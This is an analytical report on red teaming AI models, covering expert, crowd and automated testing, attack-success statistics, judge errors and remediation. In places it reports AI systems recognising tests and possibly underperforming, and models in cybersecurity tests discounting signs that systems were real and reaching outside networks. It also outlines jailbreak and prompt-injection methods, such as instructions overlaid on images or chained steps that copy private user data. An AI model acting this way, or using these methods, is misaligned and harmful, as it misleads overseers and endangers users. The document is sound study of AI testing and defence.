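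The last kind of attack on the list often uses gradients, which are calculations of how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Gradients take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial products don't give. Microsoft's red team found that simpler methods often work as well or better. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* also cites a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled a detector of fraudulent sites. The pages' makers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

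In one of the Microsoft team's cases, the model accepted both text and images. When testers typed a request for help with something illegal, the model usually refused. When they put the malicious instructions on top of an image, it often complied. The team blamed insufficient safety training. Testers who had tried only typed requests would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Simple attacks can also be combined. In another operation, Microsoft's team wrote prompts in a language with little text online to identify a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the product write a script using those functions, and ran the script to copy private user data. Each stage depended on the one before, much as CISA's team used a file of old passwords to reach an organisation's servers.

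A model's strengths can make it easier to attack. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3 family of models and found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which makes them more useful but may also make them more likely to follow a jailbreak.

Long conversations need their own tests. Most of the academic researchers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used only single prompts, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates over several turns. OpenAI took these strategies from its internal red-team exercises and ran the tests without the full set of production safeguards, to see how well the model itself resisted the attacks.

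Single-prompt and multi-turn tests can give different results. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but that it did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. The single-prompt results were better on Anthropic's own website, where the model gets extra safety instructions, so even a few paragraphs of hidden text can change what a red team finds.

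### Recording and judging

OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of problem and how serious it is. Testers may also explain how they judged the severity. Keeping this record is much easier for a chatbot than for an agent, which may call other software dozens of times before anything goes wrong. For an agent, a useful record would also show which files it opened and what it sent to whom.

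One bad answer may not mean much, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it therefore sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The prompts described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. A strong pattern of male bosses and female secretaries across 50 pictures would be hard to explain as chance.

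Security flaws are usually easier to judge than harmful answers from a model. According to Microsoft's team, testers can normally reproduce and explain a security flaw, and rate its severity without much argument. When a model gives an answer that seems harmful, testers may not know how often it would happen, why it happened or whether other prompts would cause it, and they may disagree about whether it was harmful.

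At the end of an exercise, somebody has to compare the results with the company's rules, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a major challenge. If no rule covers a result, the company has to write a new rule or change how it wants the model to behave.

Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that talks aloud, found that it sometimes answered in an unintended imitation of the user's own voice. A fraudster might find that useful, but most customers would find it unpleasant. It happened without anyone defeating a safeguard, and a test that counted only forbidden answers would probably have missed it.

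Language models can judge some of the answers. Microsoft's team found that the models work well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, the team had to ask specialists whether an answer was dangerous. GPT-5.6's jailbreak tests also require judgement, because OpenAI scores an answer by whether it would meaningfully help someone cause harm.

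Judging responses is different again when the user isn't hostile. To test how a model treats distressed users, Microsoft's testers held long conversations in which they played people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The guidelines give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and a list of possible harms grouped by severity, so that they can explain why a polite answer was still a bad one.

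### What experts find

Experts are most useful when the danger depends on whether an answer is correct. SecureBio used automated tests, but its virologists also questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand to see which questions it could answer correctly and which it would refuse.

Even the automated tests needed expert interpretation. In some of the DNA-order conversations, the model seemed to partly refuse by replacing the dangerous sequence with a harmless one, but it kept helping the user evade the checks. SecureBio pointed out that the user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence, so the substitution offered less protection than it seemed to.

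The newest models are making this work harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. The model's score excludes questions it refused, so it measures knowledge rather than what a customer could get. Still, an expert who would fail most of these questions can't easily tell whether a new answer is brilliant or wrong. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that testers would need more and more knowledge to judge a capable model.

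Developers now use several outside groups to test one release. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that four private red-team organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They combined human experts with automated methods and concentrated on attacks that worked across many examples. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing of weapons risks, hacking and harmful manipulation.

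The results often apply only to the version the experts tested, so a company can't assume that a new model will resist attacks as well as the old one did. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse with GPT-6.2 and had to adjust what the models would refuse.

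Experts who test AI models also face a version of the secrecy problem found in security exercises. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the testers will think it safer than it is. Google's Gemini report also has a section, in its weapons tests, on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it deliberately underperformed.

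The biggest weakness of experts is that there are few of them, and a small group can't try everything that millions of users will. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5 in 2025, yet at least three groups of researchers reported jailbreaks after its release. The testers may still have found many other problems before then.

### What crowds find

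A crowd includes more people, and more kinds of people, than a small team of experts. The paid workers in Anthropic's 2022 project made 38,961 attacks, and the harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Models trained on people's judgements of their answers became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model showed no such trend. A few experts could hardly have made enough attempts to compare so many models.

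The DEF CON competition in 2023 drew thousands of people, but its organisers chose the challenges and decided what would earn points. Contestants who wanted to win had more reason to work on listed challenges, such as those involving fake credit card numbers or wrong sums, than to pursue an unlisted problem they noticed, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a frightened tenant.

Crowd exercises have changed since Gray Swan opened its Arena in September 2024. People compete there for prize money by trying to make AI systems break their rules, and at first most of the targets were chatbots. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that contestants jailbroke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants,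 the best of whom was a lawyer from Melbourne, could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a competition on prompt injection against AI agents. The competition offered $300,000 in prizes, and its sponsors included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November. A contestant might have to hide text on a fake website or a forum and get an agent to act on that text.

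This takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's chat channel still has about 15,000 people, but he thinks the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates. He believes an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice.

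Crowds are valuable because they include people like the Melbourne lawyer, who don't think like security researchers. If only security researchers can set up the attack, a contest will get more attempts but not many new ideas. Gray Swan says the beginners' challenges help, and they may, but it has an interest in saying so.

Members of the public usually get to test only the product with its safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, but it vets the participants and makes them sign confidentiality agreements. These contests are closer to red teaming by a large team of experts.

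A crowd can spend many hours testing a model and still miss the important attack. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, in which a company pays people for the flaws they report. According to the website XOOMAR, they found no universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. A jailbreak of the model nevertheless led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new filter, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so the bounty result could still have been correct, but it was a poor guide to whether somebody would find a jailbreak that mattered.

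### What programs find

Automated red teaming of language models goes back to a 2022 DeepMind project led by Perez, in which a model wrote questions that drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot. The researchers also changed that model's instructions and found groups of people the chatbot tended to insult, and cases in which it gave out real phone numbers as its own.

The program's success depended on the classifier that judged the replies. The program could search far more conversations than a person could read, but an insult the classifier missed would have counted as a safe answer. The researchers also had to recognise phone numbers as a possible problem before they could look for them in the replies.

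Many later programs let the attacking model read the target's answer and a judge's score after each failure, so that it can improve its next attempt. Microsoft's free PyRIT software lets testers combine such methods with lists of prompts, encodings and automatic judges. Microsoft's team adopted it because there were too many products to test by hand. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes another approach, in which an attacker trained by trial and error got up to 200 attempts.

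The scale has grown quickly. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a widely used AI chip. It promised to continue the search after release. Outsiders can also work at a large scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, making hundreds of thousands of attempts.

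This kind of search works well for finding a universal jailbreak because the goal is clear, the program can measure its progress, and tedium doesn't affect it. It is less suited to finding something like GPT-4o's voice imitation, because nobody had told the testers to listen for it.

The adversary's role has several parts, and programs can take over some of them more fully than others.

| Part of the role | What a program can do | What still mostly needs a person |
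|---|---|---|
| Choosing a harm | Work through a list and suggest variations | Notice a harm that nobody has listed, and decide how much it matters |
| Trying attacks | Make thousands of attempts in many languages and learn from the answers | Tell whether a hundred successes are really one weakness |
| Breaking into a network | Find and follow a route without help | Decide what it may touch, and stop it |
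| Deceiving people | Write emails or hold a spoken conversation | Walk past the front desk |
| Judging the result | Recognise hate speech or explicit content | Assess specialised advice, or how a reply would affect someone in distress |

Microsoft's team argued that people are still essential for setting priorities, designing attacks on whole systems, and defining new kinds of harm. Its paper covered operations up to October 2024, and the claim about designing attacks has held up least well since then. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra could get through the UK institute's simulated network on their own, so a program can now do much of a security red team's technical work.

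The argument that people are needed to set priorities and judge harm has held up better. A program can spend a week trying to get customer records, but somebody has to know that those records are what a real criminal would want. A program could also ask the bank assistant about missed loan payments in 50 languages and find hundreds of different answers, but the lending staff would still have to say which ones were wrong.

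Cost is another reason to use both people and software. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI's testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps by hand, after which GPT-4 generated many more prompts of the same kind. Another GPT-4 program then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them, which showed how far the gaps extended. A program can also run first, leaving experts to examine the strangest results.

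### When the test reaches the real world

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of at least five cases in 2026 in which models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four others in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

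A security red team relies on its members to read the rules of engagement and recognise systems outside the scope. A model that has been told everything is simulated may not recognise such a system. The limits therefore have to be built into the test environment, with no connection to outside systems unless the test needs one, and somebody has to check the connections before the model starts. Since that check can fail, a person should also monitor the test and be able to stop it.

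Gray Swan does some of this. It attacks its own simulated environments to see whether a model could escape, has outsiders do the same, and monitors the agents for signs of escape. The Arena's rules also require a human to direct each agent. The company bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't, which gives contestants a reason to pay attention. But a person may struggle to follow an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes.

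### The effect on testers

Testers may spend their days reading abuse, sexual material or instructions for violence, and they have to think like the people who want such content. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can lower productivity or cause psychological harm, especially for people from marginalised groups. A tester who belongs to a minority may have to ask the model for hateful content about that minority and then rate how harmful the answer is.

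Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent for testers. Microsoft's team adds that testers need to be able to step back from the work when necessary. These measures are sensible, but informed consent is difficult in exploratory work because nobody knows in advance what the model will produce. It would help to ask for consent again when the subject changes, and to let testers refuse a topic without losing pay.

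Contests raise a further difficulty because contestants may be working alone late at night for a prize, without a manager who might notice their distress as an employee's manager might. Organisers could at least label the disturbing challenges and offer others with equal prizes.

Classifiers can spare people some of the reading by sorting the obvious cases, and Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated methods to reduce the time people spend on unpleasant material. However, the remaining cases may be the hardest, so a tester could read fewer examples but find the work more distressing. Some tests also require people to write disturbing material themselves. In multi-turn conversations, Microsoft's testers had to play a user who wanted to self-harm and pay close attention to how the replies made them feel.

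## What a result shows and how it is measured

A red team that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has proved that the chatbot's safeguards can fail. A month of failed attempts proves much less, because the next person may try something else. CSET likewise concluded from a December 2024 workshop on AI testing that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. CSET calls a result a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, and warns that people often take "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

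The same asymmetry applies to security red teams, but their reports mostly describe how one attack went. AI red teams often report a percentage, which looks more like a measurement of how safe the model is.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

The percentage reported from a red-team test is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of working, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%.

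| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A run of failed attempts can put an upper limit on the likely success rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and they all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the team would still have about a 5% chance of seeing that result. It can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

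If every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 failed attempts and no successes. Even then, a product that received a million such attempts might give up to 1,000 forbidden answers.

### Attackers who learn

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. But a real attacker reads the refusal and changes the next message, so later attempts may be more likely to work than earlier ones. Attempts can also be too similar. If a team tries 300 versions of one trick, they may all fail for the same reason, which would teach the team little more than a single failure. In either case, the 1% limit covers only attacks like the ones the team tried.

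*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much a result can depend on the strength of the attack. It tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. The paper's attacks, which were adapted to each defence and used a lot of computing power, got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap for AI agents. Some defences did well against a fixed list of injections, but attackers who could watch the results and revise their hidden text succeeded up to 50% of the time. That figure comes from the most successful attack on each defence, so a typical attacker would do worse.

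Contest results also show that some attempts are more likely to succeed than others. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in a contest in the company's Arena in November 2026, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's rules. The average was about 1,260 messages per person. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some of the others may have sent just a few messages, but skill and the choice of target probably mattered too.

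### When two rates can be compared

People often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak works better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons are valid only if both rates estimate the same kind of thing and measure it accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, and the paper identifies published jailbreak studies that make similarly mismatched comparisons.

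In one study, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method collected 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the older one got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. These figures therefore don't show that the new method is better.

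Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often simply repeating a request succeeds. They put 160 requests from another study to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who announces a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the request 50 times.

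Models with the same average failure rate can also differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. Two models might each give a forbidden answer 10% of the time, but the first does so one time in ten on every request, while the second does so every time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. After 50 tries per request, an attacker would have succeeded on more than 99% of requests to the first model but still only 10% of requests to the second.

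The choice of requests also affects what a result shows. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category, which made it look like a serious weakness.

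Studies also define success differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts a partial answer with many caveats as harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts only answers with specific detail that someone could act on. Neither study requires the instructions in an answer to be correct. The brief given to the attackers can also affect the result, as Feffer and colleagues found when they changed only the brief.

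### Errors by the judge

In most large tests, another AI model decides whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such judges with people's verdicts on 596 answers. One was a classifier built for this job, and the others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The middle column below is calculated from the error rates Gao reports.

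| Judge | Answers marked harmful | Harmful answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | The standard for the others |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% |

A researcher could therefore report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers. Gao also put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers that the general-purpose judges had correctly flagged, and this changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. These were small models and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current leading model would probably do better. But readers can't know how much better unless researchers check their judge's verdicts against people's and publish the result.

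Trying each request many times makes a judge's mistakes more likely to distort the result. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random. After 392 tries per request, the model will seem to have failed on about 98% of the requests, because the judge will have flagged at least one answer to each of those.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false alarms from automated judges inflated the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. People labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 of them were. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful answers from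 the harmless ones. Sometimes the judges all agreed and were wrong.

The "coin flip" in the title somewhat understates the judges' accuracy. People labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify and make up most of the answers in such tests. The judges would score much better on a full set of answers, but the doubtful answers determine the success rate.

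A judge can also make one model look safer than another when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For one model, the judge finds 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 60%. For the other, it finds 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so it reports 46%, and the difference of 14 percentage points comes entirely from the judge.

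### The cost of breaking a model

Instead of a success rate, a red team can estimate what an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether four leading models would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They randomly combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red teamer put together another 500.

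The researchers tested each attack on eight requests in each area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that area. Finding one costs roughly the price of an attempt multiplied by the number of attacks an attacker would have to try and the number of attempts needed to test each.

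| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The AI Security Leaderboard is a fairer comparison than most, because every model faced the same attacks and the same judge. Its ranking is more reliable than its cost estimates. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 at $24, while a table in the technical report puts it at $206. The lower figure apparently divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one models a single attacker who tests attacks for reliability and stops at the first that passes. When Timm and colleagues varied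 their other assumptions, the estimates changed but the order of the models didn't.

The $14,000 figure comes from the rule of three. It is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, so a lucky attacker could pay less. It also applies only to random searches with FAR.AI's toolkit, which excludes attacks that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run at this scale. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute had announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI says its result is not a certificate of safety.

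The judge's errors also affect these results. Measured against human verdicts on 600 answers, the verdicts of FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The 75% threshold protects against false alarms, because a useless attack would need dozens of them to pass, but it makes missed successes more serious. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that always worked would score about 67% and wouldn't count.

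The misses can't be quite that even, because the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But random search found none for biology on any of the four models in the table, and the judge may be part of the reason.

### Expert hours and single attempts

The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads the team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The team had broken every system it tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

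Measuring how many hours experts need to break a model's safeguards is more realistic than testing a fixed list of prompts, because experts learn as they attack. But the result also depends on a few people and their tools. If one model lasts seven hours and the next lasts only two, the second model's safeguards may be worse, or the experts may have got better. Safeguards that take experts seven hours to break may be a strong barrier to an angry teenager but hardly any barrier to an intelligence agency.

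Gray Swan's tracker instead gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the model, which avoids comparing a result from one try with a result from 392. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

If attempts were independent, 100 of them would raise the two chemical figures to about 76% and 99.7%, so the fourfold difference between the single-attempt figures would matter much less. The single-attempt figure is most useful when an attacker can't keep trying, for example because the company quickly closes the account. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

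### Scoring the request and the answer

All these measures treat an attack as either a success or a failure. That is a problem in cybersecurity, where the same answer can help an attacker or a defender. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and other clients, scores the request and the answer separately.

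Graders decide how harmful the request is before they see the answer, so that a dangerous answer doesn't make the request look malicious or a harmless one make it look innocent. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to choose a target.

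The two scores together decide whether a finding is critical, high or medium. For example, a working tool that could attack other people's code is a medium finding if the user asked for a tool to scan their own code for weaknesses, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation because attackers may split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

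In September 2026, Scale put 1,849 hacking prompts to six models. The worst, whose weights anyone can download, broke the rules on 44% of them. The closed models from leading developers all stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. These rates don't show how many of the findings were critical, which is much of what the scoring system adds. Scale also used single prompts and an AI judge, so some of the earlier doubts apply here too.

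Scale and Gray Swan both sell testing, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Both companies benefit if developers think they need outside testing, but they would lose business if clients stopped trusting their results. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine their methods, but not to dismiss their numbers.

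### What security red teams measure

A security red team's main result is whether it reached its objective, such as control of the organisation's central login system. It can also report how long it took to get in, how long the defenders took to notice, and how long they took to respond. In CISA's 2023 exercise, the defenders still hadn't found the team after five months, so the time to detection is known only to be longer than that.

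Measures such as the amount of money moved and the time taken to notice are easier to connect to harm than a percentage is. Suppose a red team reports that 2% of the hidden instructions it tried on a bank's AI assistant worked. The bank wouldn't know whether anyone could have lost money. If the team reports that it moved £5,000 out of a test account and the fraud staff noticed after 40 minutes, the bank knows what went wrong and how long it had to stop the payment.

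A security red team exercise gives only one result. The team can't keep repeating a secret attack, because the defenders would soon recognise it. If the team fails to reach its objective, the defences may be good, or the team may have been unlucky or short of time. AI red teams have an advantage here because they can repeat an attack on a model thousands of times.

Tests of AI hackers are starting to combine the two approaches. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the simulated network the two Astra models got through was the hardest the AI Security Institute had built. Reaching the end shows what the models can do, but not how quickly or cheaply. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), an interviewee from a company that sells continuous AI red teaming says new tests should measure the effort or cost of an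 attack. He also wants test environments that resemble real systems, to show how quickly a model can get past security controls or move through a network.

### What a release decision needs

Companies use results like these when they decide whether to release a model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. The policies that METR first studied in 2024 all set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and committed the companies to testing whether their models were approaching those thresholds.

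One confirmed success can be enough to delay a release if the harm is serious. A failed search needs much more behind it before a company can use it as a reason to go ahead. At a minimum, the people deciding need to know:

- which adversary the red team played, and exactly which version of the model and safeguards it attacked
- who made the attempts, how many they made, how long they had, and whether they could adapt
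- what counted as a success, and how often the judge disagreed with people
- what range of success rates the results allow, and not just the average
- how serious the successful attacks were

Readers of a red-team result should also know how the same attacks did against the model without its safeguards. CSET suggests including this comparison whenever an exercise tests safeguards. If a red team can't get a useful answer about nerve agents even from the model without safeguards, its failure against the finished product is little evidence that the safeguards work. The model may not know the answer, or the team may not be good enough at asking.

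CSET also suggests measuring how much a prompt has to change before it gets past the safeguards on different versions of a model. This would be easy to calculate, but a one-word change may take weeks to find, so it is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

The company should decide before the test what result would stop the release. It might stop the release if experts who have a week and are free to adapt their attacks find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Without a rule like that, a company that learns a few days before launch that 2% of attacks succeed will be tempted to decide that 2% is acceptable.

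## How findings reach the defenders

The people who find a weakness usually don't repair it. At Microsoft, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. This frees the red team to attack the next product, but somebody has to hand over every finding, and findings can get lost on the way.

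### Repairing a network

In 2023 CISA's red team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left in a shared folder, and used them to take over an organisation's login system. A well-run organisation would first rate how serious such a finding is. Security teams can score software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but they have to use their own judgement for a stray file. This one would rate near the top because its passwords let the red team take over the login system.

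The finding then needs an owner, probably the head of the team that runs the login system, since the employee who left the file has gone. The owner deletes the file and changes the passwords. The defenders might add a detection rule, such as an alert when one of those accounts logs in from an unfamiliar machine. Finally, a tester tries the attack again.

Changing the passwords might take an afternoon, but they had stayed the same for more than eight years, apparently because nobody had to change them, and fixing that would take longer. A retest that tried only the old passwords would not show whether it had been fixed.

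A US Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2024) sets out a similar process for military networks. Each part of the department names one official to track red team findings and the response to them. After an exercise, the organisation under test writes a plan for how and when it will correct the weaknesses found. It records whether it has fixed each weakness, reduced the risk or accepted it, and sends the reports to officials who check the repairs.

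The organisation must also destroy its lists of the red team's internet addresses and unblock any it has blocked. A block left in place would keep out the next red team but not a real attacker, so the network would look safer than it was.

### Repairing an AI system

AI findings can be repaired in more ways than security findings, but most of the repairs are less likely to be permanent. Suppose the message in a one-cent payment makes the imaginary bank assistant show a fake security warning. The bank and the model's developer could respond in several ways.

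| Response | What it would mean here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer trains the model to ignore instructions in examples of such messages | Instructions that don't resemble the examples |
| Filter | Another program blocks messages that look like instructions | Messages that the filter misses |
| Product change | The assistant no longer reads messages from strangers | Instructions in help pages or other text |
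| Limit on access | Only some customers can ask about payments | Attacks on those customers |
| Delayed release | The feature waits until another repair works | The weakness itself, until someone repairs it |
| Reusable test | The bank repeats the attack on every new version | Attacks that the test doesn't include |
| Accepted risk | A manager decides that the bank can bear the likely losses | Everything |

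A careful bank would combine several of these. The product change is probably the most dependable, because a message that the model never reads can't mislead it. Sinha and colleagues similarly recommend designs that stay safe even if the model itself isn't secure. But with this change, the assistant could no longer use the message to tell a customer what a payment was for.

Two organizations may also need to act on the same finding. A bank that rents a model from its developer can change the app and add a filter, but only the developer can retrain the model. The problem will go unfixed if each expects the other to act.

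### Why patched jailbreaks come back

Programmers can often fix a security flaw with a small change to the code. For example, if a website fails to check what visitors type into a form, a few extra lines will check it. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no similar line to correct. Training the model to refuse a hundred known jailbreaks makes those and similar ones less likely to work, but an attacker who fails with a request for a play can try a poem, a translation or a longer conversation.

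Blocking an attack can leave the underlying weakness in place. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. OpenAI then blocked such requests, which stopped the attack but left the memorised passages in the model. The block also didn't help other companies whose models had memorised their own training data.

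Some AI weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered slightly so that a program mislabels them. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade and made little progress. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on for years.

Conventional computing has similar problems. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is also insecure, but engineers can't replace it because too many systems depend on it. Instead, they patch against known attacks, make other attacks harder, and add layers of defence.

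Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to record weaknesses the way security teams do. One public catalogue, CWE, lists kinds of weakness, and another, CVE, lists flaws in particular products. AI red teams would record a weakness that nobody can patch as a class, and give each way of exploiting it in a specific system its own entry.

For the bank, the class would be "the model follows instructions in text it reads", and the fake warning would be one instance. Once the attack stopped working, the bank could close the instance but keep the class open, so the next red team would know to try help pages and emails. If the bank used one entry for both, marking it "fixed" would suggest that prompt injection had been solved.

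The hard part would be telling one class from another. A jailbreak that uses a play and one that uses a poem may exploit the same weakness in a model's training, but developers often can't tell why a jailbreak works, so they may file the two separately.

### Rounds of breaking and fixing

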